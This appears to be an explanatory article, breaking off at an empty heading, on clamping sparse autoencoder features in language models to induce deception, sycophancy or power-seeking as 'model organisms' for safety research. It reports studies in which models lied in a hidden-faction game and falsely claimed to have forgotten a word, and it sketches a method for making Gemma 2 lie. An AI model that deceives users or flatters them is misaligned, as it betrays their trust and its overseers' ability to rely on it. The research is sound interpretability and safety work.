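# Clamping sparse autoencoder features to induce deceptive, sycophantic or power-seeking behavior

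## What it means to clamp a feature

Feature clamping changes a language model's behavior by editing its internal computation while it runs. A researcher finds a *feature*, a pattern in the model's internal numbers that tends to appear along with one recognizable concept, and holds it at a fixed value on every piece of text the model reads or writes. The prompt and the model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. Researchers have clamped features for landmarks and bugs in computer code, but also for flattery, secrecy and the desire for power, which is why the method interests people who study how AI systems might go wrong. The method is appealing mainly because researchers hope it can change one trait without affecting the rest of the model's behavior, and do so better than older ways of steering, though it is not settled whether it can.

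The best-known example is a public demonstration by the AI company Anthropic. *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), a notice dated May 23, invited people to try a version of Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's mid-sized model at the time, in which Anthropic had turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Users who clicked a small bridge icon on the Claude website got a model that brought nearly every topic back to the bridge. According to Anthropic, the model would suggest spending $10 on the bridge toll, and when asked for a love story, it would write about a car longing to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. The blogger Simon Willison (2024), in a post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, asked for names for a pet pelican, and the first suggestion was "Golden Gate". A recipe that Willison reprinted included steps to wipe away any fog and pour warm chocolate over the bridge. An on-screen message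 warned users not to expect "reasonable" responses. The model was available for about 24 hours.

Anthropic said that the demonstration used neither a system prompt telling the model to pretend to be a bridge nor fine-tuning. A system prompt is extra text that the developer attaches to every input, and fine-tuning is further training on new examples, which changes the weights. Anthropic called the intervention "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations. That seems a fair description of what the engineers altered, which was one feature out of millions. It fits the change in behavior less well, because the model brought up the bridge when discussing pelicans and recipes. Much of the disagreement about clamping is about how broadly it affects behavior.

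### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each of the model's layers computes a long list of numbers, called an activation. In a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, which later layers read. Most steering methods edit the residual stream because a change made halfway through the model reaches every later layer.

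An activation with, say, 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. The idea that makes steering thinkable is that concepts correspond to directions in this space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, split the idea into two claims: that an activation breaks down into parts which people can understand independently, and that each part is a direction. If both hold, an activation $h$ is a weighted sum,

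$$h = \sum_i f_i\, w_i ,$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of concept $i$ and $f_i$ is how strongly that concept is present. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen". There is also an argument from construction. Most of a network's arithmetic is linear, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in one step, whereas a concept stored in some more tangled form would take several. All this remains a hypothesis, and steering leans on it heavily. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which presents feature-based tools for the Qwen family of models, states it as the premise of the method: if a concept is a direction, then pushing an activation along that direction should move the model's computation toward the concept.

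Finding the directions is the hard part. Most single neurons in a language model are poor candidates because they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network can use this to represent many more concepts than it has dimensions, provided that few of them are present at once.

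Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in very small networks. They trained one to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers said they did not know how far these results carry over to real networks.

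Superposition causes interference. If two feature directions are not quite at right angles, a reading along one picks up a little of the other. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case of two features sharing a single dimension. A decoder that can ignore small values recovers both almost perfectly when they are rare enough, while any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Superposition therefore works because most features are zero most of the time and the network can filter out faint signals.

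Clamping makes both conditions less likely to hold. Suppose two feature directions have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.1. When the first feature has a value of 1, a reading along the second shows a spurious 0.1, which later layers may well filter out. If the first is clamped at 10, the spurious reading is 1, the same as if the second feature were active at 1. This case is idealized, but it gives a reason to doubt that changing the activation along one direction changes only one concept. Researchers often do clamp features well above their normal range. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the research paper behind the bridge demonstration, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) set the bridge feature to ten times its observed maximum.

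### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separate network meant to undo superposition. It represents an activation as a few active features from a very large learned set, called its dictionary, and then rebuilds the activation from those features. Nobody specifies in advance which concepts the features should represent.

In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the activation is first rescaled by a constant, so that its squared length averages $D$, the number of dimensions in the residual stream. Call the result $\mathbf{x}$. The encoder computes a value for each of $F$ features:

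$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot \mathbf{x} + a_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ is a learned list of $D$ numbers that acts as a template for feature $i$; the dot product measures how well the activation matches the template. The number $a_i$ is a learned offset that sets how good the match must be. ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, so a feature is either off or positive. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

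$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + f_1\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F\mathbf{d}_F$$

The hat marks $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ as a reconstruction. The vector $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant baseline, and $\mathbf{d}_i$, which is also learned, is the decoder direction of feature $i$: what that feature contributes to the activation when it is on. Apart from the baseline, this is the weighted sum of concept directions from before, with learned guesses in place of the unknown $w_i$. Training adjusts the templates, the offsets, the decoder directions and the baseline to make the following loss small:

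$$\mathcal{L} = \Big\langle\, \|\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\big(f_1\|\mathbf{d}_1\| + \dots + f_F\|\mathbf{d}_F\|\big) \Big\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an average over many activations, and $\|\cdot\|$ is ordinary length. The first term penalizes bad reconstruction. The second penalizes active features, and $\lambda$, which Templeton and colleagues set to 5, controls its weight relative to the first. The penalty includes the decoder length because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate, without making the features any sparser.

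Neither term measures whether a feature makes sense to people. Researchers found afterward that the surviving features often do, by looking at the text on which each feature is most active. Almost all of the bridge feature's strongest activations are on references to the bridge. It is also the most active feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in every language that Templeton and colleagues show, and it responds to photographs, although the SAE was trained only on text. Its weaker activations are less specific and include other bridges and tourist sights.

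### The three Sonnet dictionaries and what they leave out

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The SAEs had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. In each one, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, or under 0.03% of the features in even the smallest SAE.

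Roughly 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning that they never activated over a sample of ten million tokens. That leaves about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million working features. Templeton and colleagues think it quite likely that they are orders of magnitude short of finding everything the model represents. They estimate that getting all the features with their method would take much more computing power than training the model itself.

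The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. If a researcher clamped a feature and passed only the SAE's reconstruction to the later layers, the model would run on a degraded copy of its own activations, and any odd behavior might come from the degradation rather than the feature. Templeton and colleagues avoided this by splitting each activation into the reconstruction and an error term, changing one feature in the reconstruction, and adding the error term back unchanged. The edit then lies entirely along one decoder direction, and clamping the feature to the value it already had leaves the model's behavior exactly as it was.

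Even when the error term is kept, its contents have no labels and cannot be clamped. If a model's tendency to flatter depends partly on structure that the dictionary missed, clamping the flattery feature leaves that part unchanged. A smaller problem is shrinkage, in which the sparsity penalty makes SAEs systematically underestimate the values of active features. Some of a feature's own contribution therefore ends up in the error term, so clamping the feature to zero probably does not remove it completely.

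Shi and colleagues point out that a feature people can describe well need not be one that the network uses. They also report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. Intervening on a feature therefore gives better evidence of what it does than reading its label. For example, the code-error feature in the 1-million dictionary activates on a misspelled variable name in Python, C or Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to three times its maximum, the model reported an error in code that had none. When they clamped it to a large negative value on code with a real bug, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the bug. Both results matched the feature's label, which had come from reading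 text.

### Dense steering vectors

Researchers were steering models before they had dictionaries, and the older method is still the natural rival. A dense steering vector is a direction that comes straight from examples. The researcher collects text that shows a trait and comparable text that does not, runs both through the model, and subtracts the average activation on the second set from the average on the first. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) writes the recipe out for $N$ matched pairs:

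$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{h}(x_i^{+}) - \mathbf{h}(x_i^{-})\right), \qquad \mathbf{h}(x) \leftarrow \mathbf{h}(x) + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

In this formula, $x_i^{+}$ is the example with the trait, $x_i^{-}$ is the paired example without it, and $\mathbf{h}$ is the residual stream at one chosen layer and token position. The second expression describes the steering, in which the researcher adds $\mathbf{v}$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the residual stream while the model runs.

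To build a flattery vector, for example, one might write a few hundred questions in which a user shares a bad poem, and pair a gushing answer to each with an honest one. Averaging the differences across pairs preserves what the gushing answers share and the honest ones lack.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the two standard versions of this method. Activation Addition uses a single pair and adds the vector at one token position. Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs and adds the vector at every position while the model writes. A related method, Inference-Time Intervention, works on individual attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) and is meant specifically to make the model more truthful.

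The weakness is that subtraction captures everything the answers in one set have in common, including traits the researcher didn't intend. A gushing answer, for example, is probably also longer and warmer than an honest one, with more exclamation marks. Some of these confounds are easy to remove. Many datasets pose multiple-choice questions, and if the bad answer were always option A, the vector would partly mean "say A", so *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) shuffles the letters at random. Differences in wording can be a subtler confound, because an activation carries information about the current token as well as its context. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) matches each activation from the positive set to its nearest neighbor in the negative set before subtracting, so that what the two tokens share cancels out.

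A difference of averages is called "dense" because nothing in how it is computed favors a description that uses only a few features. It generally has some overlap with many features in an SAE's dictionary, whereas an SAE feature's decoder direction is, by construction, a single entry in that dictionary.

The two methods differ in a second way that people easily confuse with the first. Steering with a dense vector adds it to the existing activations, whereas clamping sets a feature to a fixed value. But a researcher can also add an SAE decoder direction as if it were a dense vector, which is how *Qwen-Scope* defines feature steering. Many results treated as clamping come from adding, and a comparison between a clamped feature and a dense vector may compare directions, operations, or both.

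### Why researchers want models with bad traits

Researchers deliberately make models deceptive or sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear) for the same reason that biologists breed animals with a disease, which is to study the problem. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 post by researchers at Anthropic, proposed this approach for AI. Researchers had hardly any direct evidence about the failures that worried people most, such as a model that behaves well in training and pursues something else afterward. A model that is good at deception would evade detection, so the post argued for starting with models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive. Researchers could then study what causes such failures and test whether safety methods catch or remove them.

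This is now common practice. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), for instance, uses models with induced faults, including sycophancy, to test whether a training technique amplifies or suppresses misbehavior.

Researchers usually make model organisms by fine-tuning, which can damage the model as well as install the intended trait. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined two published collections of these models. In one, small models that had learned a hidden rule for yes-or-no decisions kept 85.7% of the original model's score on a chat benchmark, but only 46.7% on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. In the other, two models showed their trained quirk equally often, but on ordinary questions one answered normally and the other repeated itself. The damage also seemed to distort research, because how well some interpretability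 tools recovered the hidden behavior rose and fell with the model's overall quality. Wang and colleagues recovered much of the lost quality by training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so the damage is common in fine-tuning but not inevitable.

Clamping is another way to induce a trait in a model. A clamped model can serve some of the same purposes as a model organism, though it isn't one in the sense that Wang and colleagues use, because nobody has fine-tuned it. The researcher knows exactly what changed, can adjust the clamp's strength, and can remove it in the middle of a conversation to restore the original model.

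A clamped model cannot show how the trait would arise by itself. The 2023 post ranks demonstrations by realism, from behavior that appears only when researchers explicitly train or prompt for it up to behavior that emerges despite efforts to prevent it. Clamping belongs near the bottom of that scale. Anthropic similarly said that the presence of a feature for sycophantic praise in Sonnet means that Claude could be sycophantic, not that it will be.

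The argument for using features is that one labelled direction might change one trait and little else. A dense vector also picks up incidental patterns in the examples used to build it, and fine-tuning can change any weight in the network. A feature comes from training that doesn't target the trait, so nothing in that training should tie flattery to long sentences unless the model itself links them. The researcher can also inspect the feature on thousands of passages before using it. Templeton and colleagues add that although training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, it only has to be done once and yields millions of directions. Finding a relevant one usually takes no more than a few well-chosen prompts, while a dense vector may need a new dataset for each concept. A dictionary can also reveal directions that nobody would have thought to build a dataset for.

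This argument is mostly about where the direction comes from. It gives some reason to expect cleaner behavior, but the label describes when a feature is active in ordinary text. A clamp holds the feature on where it would normally be off, often at values it never reaches without intervention. Templeton and colleagues said they had not rigorously evaluated their features against other steering methods.

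## Choosing a feature that drives the trait

A feature's label describes the text that activates it, but a researcher who wants to make a model deceptive needs to know how clamping the feature affects later layers by pushing activations along its decoder direction. SAE training only loosely links the text that activates a feature to the effect of clamping it, because the loss doesn't depend on what the model writes.

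For a trait like deception, the text that activates a feature can be a poor guide to what clamping the feature does. A model trained on thousands of novels needs some way to represent that a character is lying, and a feature that does this will be active on stories about liars even if the model itself is honest. Templeton and colleagues warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. They found a Sonnet feature for biding one's time and hiding one's strength, and several of the passages that activate it most read like film dialogue about revenge. An Anthropic study of 29 features, many of them related to social bias, found that the activating text did not reliably predict what steering would do.

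Most searches therefore begin with a cheap method that produces candidates and end with an intervention that tests them.

### Searching the labels

The quickest method is to search the feature labels for "deception". For many published dictionaries, a language model has already written a short label for each feature based on the passages that activate it most. The search fails if the dictionary has no feature for the concept. For example, Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. A worse problem is that a label can accurately describe the text that activates a feature even if the feature is useless for steering.

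DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested whether features labeled as deception activate when a model lies. They wrote a game in which the model secretly leads one faction, the other players demand to know which side it is on, and an honest answer would probably lose it the game. All 38 models they tested lied at least once. They then examined Google's Gemma 2 with GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs for that model. Four features, labeled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts", did not activate during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions activated reliably.

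The same researchers also tried to steer Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, using a dashboard that lets users turn labelled features up or down. They tried more than 100 features related to deception, and the model kept lying even with those features at their minimum, although turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas.

DeLeeuw and colleagues call these findings preliminary, and some models played only a few games. The steering result is also limited evidence about inducing deception, because the model was already lying. Turning a feature up could hardly show an effect, and a feature that fails to stop a lie might still make an otherwise honest model lie. But it seems clear that a label alone is poor evidence that a feature controls the trait.

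### Comparing contrasting prompts

Templeton and colleagues relied mainly on prompts. They gave Sonnet a sentence about the concept and listed the features most active on a chosen word. For "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five included one for the bridge itself, one for the word "bridge" in several languages, and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu. The top features often concerned only syntax or punctuation. To filter these out, the researchers used sets of prompts, kept the features active on all of them, and dropped any also active on comparison prompts without the concept. They sometimes had Claude write the prompts, for instance by asking it for examples of AIs pretending to be good.

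In one prompt, Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to forget a word, and the model falsely claimed that it had. They noticed that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before that reply. When they clamped the feature to twice its maximum activation, the model repeated the word and explained that it could not forget. A search for "honesty" or "deception" would probably have missed this feature.

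Choosing features by comparing lying prompts with honest ones has the same weakness as building dense vectors that way. If all the lying prompts are games and all the honest ones are trivia questions, features for games will score well, whether or not they drive lying.

Some researchers rank every feature in a dictionary by how differently it behaves on two large sets of text. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) ranked features by how much more often they were active on safety-related requests than on neutral text, and kept the top 300. They then discarded any whose decoder direction barely changed the model's output, which left 75 features for one layer of Gemma 2 9B and all 300 for Llama 3.1 8B. Finally, they added each remaining direction at increasing strength until the model's refusal rate rose by ten percentage points, which happened for 73 of the 75 Gemma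 features and all 300 Llama features.

Those success rates are high enough to raise doubt. Khan and colleagues counted refusals by keyword, and neither of their two controls involved steering with features unrelated to refusal. Steering strongly enough along many directions might have produced the same rise in refusals.

A feature's place in such a ranking is also only a rough guide to its usefulness. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) steered Gemma 2 2B by adding a weighted combination of the 100 top-ranked features. They then kept the top 50 and replaced the other 50 with features drawn at random from the next hundred, repeating the draw 32 times. Some of these combinations steered better than the original. The test was of combinations rather than single features, but it suggests that someone who inspects only the top few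 features may overlook a good one.

A related approach compares a model before and after fine-tuning gives it the trait, which avoids the need for prompts that differ only in whether they elicit the trait.

### Attribution

Attribution ranks features by their estimated effect on the model's next word. The researcher picks two possible next tokens and takes the difference between their logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. Call this difference $L$. The attribution of feature $i$ is

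$$A_i = f_i \,\big(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} L\big)$$

where $f_i$ is the feature's current value, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its decoder direction, and $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} L$ is the gradient, which gives the rate at which $L$ changes as the activation moves in each direction. The product estimates how much $L$ would fall if the feature were off. One gradient calculation covers every feature at once, whereas actually turning features off takes a separate run of the model for each. In the cases that Templeton and colleagues studied in detail, the estimates and the true effects had a correlation of 0.8.

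Templeton and colleagues' best example is a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The features that did most to favor "Sacramento" over "Albany" were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. Ranking features by activity alone would have hidden some of these, because the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt and the California feature the 97th. Eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were among the ten with the largest true effect, compared with only three of the ten most active. Templeton and colleagues describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked, and when they used other words in place of "Albany", they got features broadly related to trivia or geography.

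The method suits refusal better than lying, because a refusal has a characteristic word and a lie usually doesn't. When a user asked how to make methamphetamine and Sonnet's answer had reached "I", the feature with the strongest attribution toward "cannot" was a general one for harm, active on text about drugs, credit-card theft and violence. Because the formula multiplies everything else by $f_i$, a feature that is off scores zero, however strongly it would affect the output if turned on. Attribution can therefore find a deception feature only on prompts where that feature is already active. The gradient also describes only the effect of small changes, so it is little help in predicting what happens when a feature is clamped at five times its maximum.

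*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) shows how much work the search can take. The researchers studied Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, using transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to reproduce what part of a layer computes. Their prompts gave the model a random string, told it to keep the string hidden, and then asked for it. Starting from words such as "private" and "confidential", they traced by hand how features influenced one another on the way to the output, and noted those related to secrecy, concealment or negation. They kept a feature only if steering it flipped the model's answer. They steered by adding or subtracting five times the feature's current value. Unlike clamping, this could not turn on a feature that was off.

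The search yielded 112 features. When Lim and colleagues turned down the ten most common, the model revealed the string in every case where it had been hiding it, so those ten clearly matter for keeping the secret. Turning them up made 21% of the open answers deceptive, but it also made half of the deceptive answers open. Because the same change moved answers in both directions, its effect looks at least partly like disruption. The scoring makes this hard to rule out, because any answer without the string counted as deceptive, which would include a garbled one. Flipped answers alone are therefore weak evidence that a feature drives deception.

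### Input and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, proposed a way to measure the two sides of a feature separately. Both measures start from the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final step directly to a feature's decoder direction, skipping the layers in between. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The 20 highest-scoring tokens form a list, $\ell$, of words the feature might be expected to promote.

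The input score is the share of the feature's favorite input tokens that appear on this list. The researchers took up to 100 passages that strongly activate the feature, noted the most active token in each, and called the set of those tokens $T$:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they ran the model on the neutral opening "In my experience," and pushed the feature hard. They then found the token on the list that the model now ranked highest among its possible next words. With $r$ for that token's rank, $p$ for its probability and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary, the score is

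$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

A high score means steering made one of the expected words likely. These words have little probability on a neutral prompt without steering, so a single steered run is usually enough. Instead of clamping the feature, the researchers added to its value ten times the value of the strongest feature on the prompt. Unlike Templeton and colleagues, they passed only the SAE's reconstruction to the later layers, without the error term.

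Two features from Gemma 2 illustrate the difference. One, in layer 8, is active on the word "primary" and has "primary" at the top of its list, which gives it an input score of 0.82. Its output score is almost zero. Steering with it at moderate strength had no recognizable effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". The other feature, in layer 22, has "hair" at the top of its list, an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model continue "She saw" with a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. When the strength was too high, the model repeated "hair".

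Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores, features in the last third had high output scores, and those in between were mostly low on both.

The researchers tested whether the output score predicts steering by generating continuations of up to 20 tokens and counting how many words from the feature's list appeared. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 words across all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with an output score of at least 0.9. Even a threshold of 0.01, which removed about 60% of the features, raised the average by about 0.4, while removing the same number at random made no significant difference. Some of the gain comes from choosing features in later layers, where the average was already about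 0.8 before filtering.

This test is partly circular, since the same list of words defines both the score and the success. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, avoids that problem by rating whether the text contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the user's instruction. Arad and colleagues ran it on two layers of Gemma 2 9B:

| Layer | AxBench's published SAE score | Arad and colleagues, no filter | Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 |
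|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 |

The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's published figures, but filtering raised the score by only 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31 compared with the paper's own unfiltered run. That still seems well worth one extra run of the model per feature.

It is less clear how far this applies to traits. The output score is high when a feature makes particular words likely, which is what one wants for hair. But a feature that made the model repeat "deceive" would score well, while one that made it lie fluently about train times could score close to zero. The trait features in Sonnet also come from a middle layer, and both scores were low in Gemma's middle layers. A low output score is therefore a weak reason to reject a candidate feature for a trait.

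### Concepts and functions

More generally, a list of expected words may be the wrong test because some features should promote different words in different prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes value-like features, which are tied to a fixed piece of information such as Paris, from pointer-like features, which support an operation such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. A copying feature should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

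They take a prompt on which a feature is active, rebuild the activation with the SAE, and run the rest of the model twice, once with the feature and once without it. Subtracting one run's logits from the other's gives a vector of changes, one for each token. They repeat this on up to 64 prompts and compare the directions of the vectors, using measures such as the average cosine similarity over all pairs of prompts. If nearly all the vectors point the same way, the feature has a single consistent effect, which they call a directed ray. If not, they check for looser patterns, such as effects that vary within only a few dimensions.

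They applied this to three kinds of SAE, each with about 65,000 features, at one layer of Gemma 2 2B. To find pointer-like features, they used tasks that depend on the prompt, including copying from random word sequences and applying rules about invented creatures, and selected features that were active on at least 90% of the examples. Removing these sets of features hurt task performance. In one SAE, removing nine of them cut accuracy on a word-labelling task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing random sets of similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. Yet of the 239 features selected across all tasks and SAEs, only three had a single consistent effect. Another three had effects that varied within a few dimensions, and the other 233 had a diffuse effect or none that the method could classify.

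For value-like features, the researchers selected those involved in recalling which country a city is in. Among the 10,632 with enough data, effects confined mainly to a few dimensions were more common, at 14% to 36% depending on the SAE. But single consistent effects were just as rare, with 25 in total.

So a feature can have a clear meaning and matter to the model's answer without pushing the next word in any fixed direction. Clamping such a feature might still work. Hoang and colleagues tested something different: they removed features from prompts where they were already active, and measured only the next token. A deception feature is presumably more like a copying feature than a Paris feature, because the false answer depends on the question. A good deception feature would therefore probably look diffuse on this measure, even if it changed the model's behavior quite consistently. Judging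 whole answers across varied prompts would show whether it did.

### From the label "deception" to a short list

Suppose a researcher wants to make Gemma 2 lie and starts with the five GemmaScope features that DeLeeuw and colleagues examined. The plan below is an illustration that DeLeeuw and colleagues did not carry out.

The four features that were inactive while the model lied stay on the list, below the secrecy feature. Their inactivity suggests that they did not contribute to those particular lies, but clamping them might still cause others. A clamp turns on features that would otherwise be off, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which would surely be inactive in an ordinary conversation about pelicans.

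The researcher can find more candidate features by writing two versions of the game that differ only in whether lying or honesty wins. Features for games, speeches and politics should be about equally active in both, so they cancel out when the versions are compared. The researcher can also use attribution, which needs a single word on which the lie depends. In this game, that word is the faction the model names after "I am a". Half the prompts should swap the factions, so that the false answer is sometimes "Liberal" and sometimes "Fascist". The researcher should keep only features that favor the false answer in both cases, because a feature that always favors "Liberal" is about politics.

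The next step is to clamp each candidate while the model answers plain factual questions that it normally gets right and has no reason to lie about. Each label suggests a way in which the feature could be a false candidate:

| Label | What the feature may do instead | Result that would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and betrayal | Make the model write about betrayal | Betrayal comes up more often, but the facts stay correct |
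| Deception and manipulation | Make the model suspicious of others | The model accuses the user of lying and says nothing false itself |
| Falsehoods in political speech | Affect only political topics | Answers on other subjects stay correct |
| Misinformation in news contexts | Make the model warn about false reports | Answers gain warnings and corrections, but no errors |
| Secrecy in interactions | Make the model withhold information | The model declines to answer but doesn't state anything false |

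The last row matters because the secrecy feature looks most promising at this point, and a scoring rule like Lim and colleagues' would count a refusal as deception.

Clamping a feature may produce false statements only because it impairs the model's recall of facts. To check, the researcher can clamp randomly chosen features at comparable strength and see whether they cause as many errors. The researcher can also let the model reason in a scratchpad before answering. If the model writes the right answer there and then gives the user a wrong one, this is much stronger evidence of deception than the wrong answer alone. If the model also gets the facts wrong in the scratchpad, the researcher should drop the feature as a candidate.

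The researcher could reasonably also turn down each surviving feature during the game to see whether the model lies less. A feature that fails this test shouldn't be disqualified, since several features may each be enough to sustain a lie. With only five labels to start from, the list could easily end up empty. The researcher would then have to return to the contrast ranking and test features further down, including some whose labels never mention deception.

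## Clamping, adding and setting the strength

After finding a candidate feature, a researcher has to choose whether to clamp it or add its decoder direction, and how strongly. Clamping and adding do the same thing on most tokens, which may be why papers often confuse the two terms. The strength matters more, because a bad choice can leave the model's behavior unchanged or turn its output into gibberish.

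### The clamping formula

Let $\mathbf{x}$ be an activation and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ the SAE's reconstruction of it. Whatever the SAE misses is the error, $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Written out with feature $i$ kept separate from the others, the activation is

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j \mathbf{d}_j + f_i \mathbf{d}_i + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

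To clamp feature $i$ at a value $c$, replace $f_i$ with $c$ and leave everything else alone, including the error:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j \mathbf{d}_j + c\, \mathbf{d}_i + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

Subtracting the first line from the second cancels everything except the terms for feature $i$, which gives

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \big(c - f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\, \mathbf{d}_i$$

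This agrees with the procedure that Templeton and colleagues describe in words in the methods appendix of *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

The final formula no longer contains the reconstruction, and it uses only the direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and the current value $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ from the SAE. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), a comparison of ways to build steering vectors, adds decoder directions instead of substituting an edited reconstruction because of reconstruction error. This is a good reason to avoid substitution when the error is discarded, as it was by Arad and colleagues, but not a reason to avoid clamping, because keeping the error solves the same problem.

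The formula sets the feature's contribution to the activation, but running the encoder again on $\mathbf{x}'$ may not return a reading of $c$. The edit changes the response of the template $\mathbf{e}_i$ by $(c - f_i)(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)$, so the new reading is $c$ only if that dot product equals 1. Other features' readings can also change because of interference from superposition.

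### How adding differs

Adding uses a fixed multiple $\alpha$ of the decoder direction:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\, \mathbf{d}_i$$

*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can do SAE research on their own, defines feature steering this way. The two formulas agree whenever $\alpha = c - f_i(\mathbf{x})$. Since $\alpha$ is fixed and $f_i$ varies from token to token, the case that matters is when the feature is off, where clamping pushes by the full $c$ and adding pushes by the full $\alpha$.

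Suppose a feature has a natural maximum of 4, its decoder direction has length 1, and the researcher chooses a strength of 8.

| Feature's own value | Push from clamping at 8 | Total after clamping | Push from adding 8 | Total after adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 12 |

The top row is by far the most common case, because a typical feature is off on nearly every token. In a conversation about pelicans, clamping the bridge feature and adding the same amount would at first have identical effects. Once the steering works and the model begins to write about the bridge, the feature also turns on by itself. Adding then still adds the full amount on top of that activation, while clamping adds less.

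Feature values are never negative, so clamping a feature at a positive value never pushes harder toward the concept than adding the same number does. Clamping can also push away from the concept, since a clamp at 2 lowers a feature whose value is 4. A weak clamp may therefore reduce a trait on the tokens where it was strongest.

If the prompt doesn't evoke a trait, results from adding are decent evidence about clamping. The evidence is weaker for traits like flattery, because a user showing off a poem may already have activated the feature.

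Some researchers also use "clamping" for an operation that needs no encoder. They measure how far the activation already extends along a direction and set that component to a fixed value:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (c - \mathbf{x}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{d}})\,\hat{\mathbf{d}}$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ is the direction scaled to length 1. This also works for dense steering vectors. The component can be negative, unlike a feature's value, so here the push can exceed $c$.

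### Negative values

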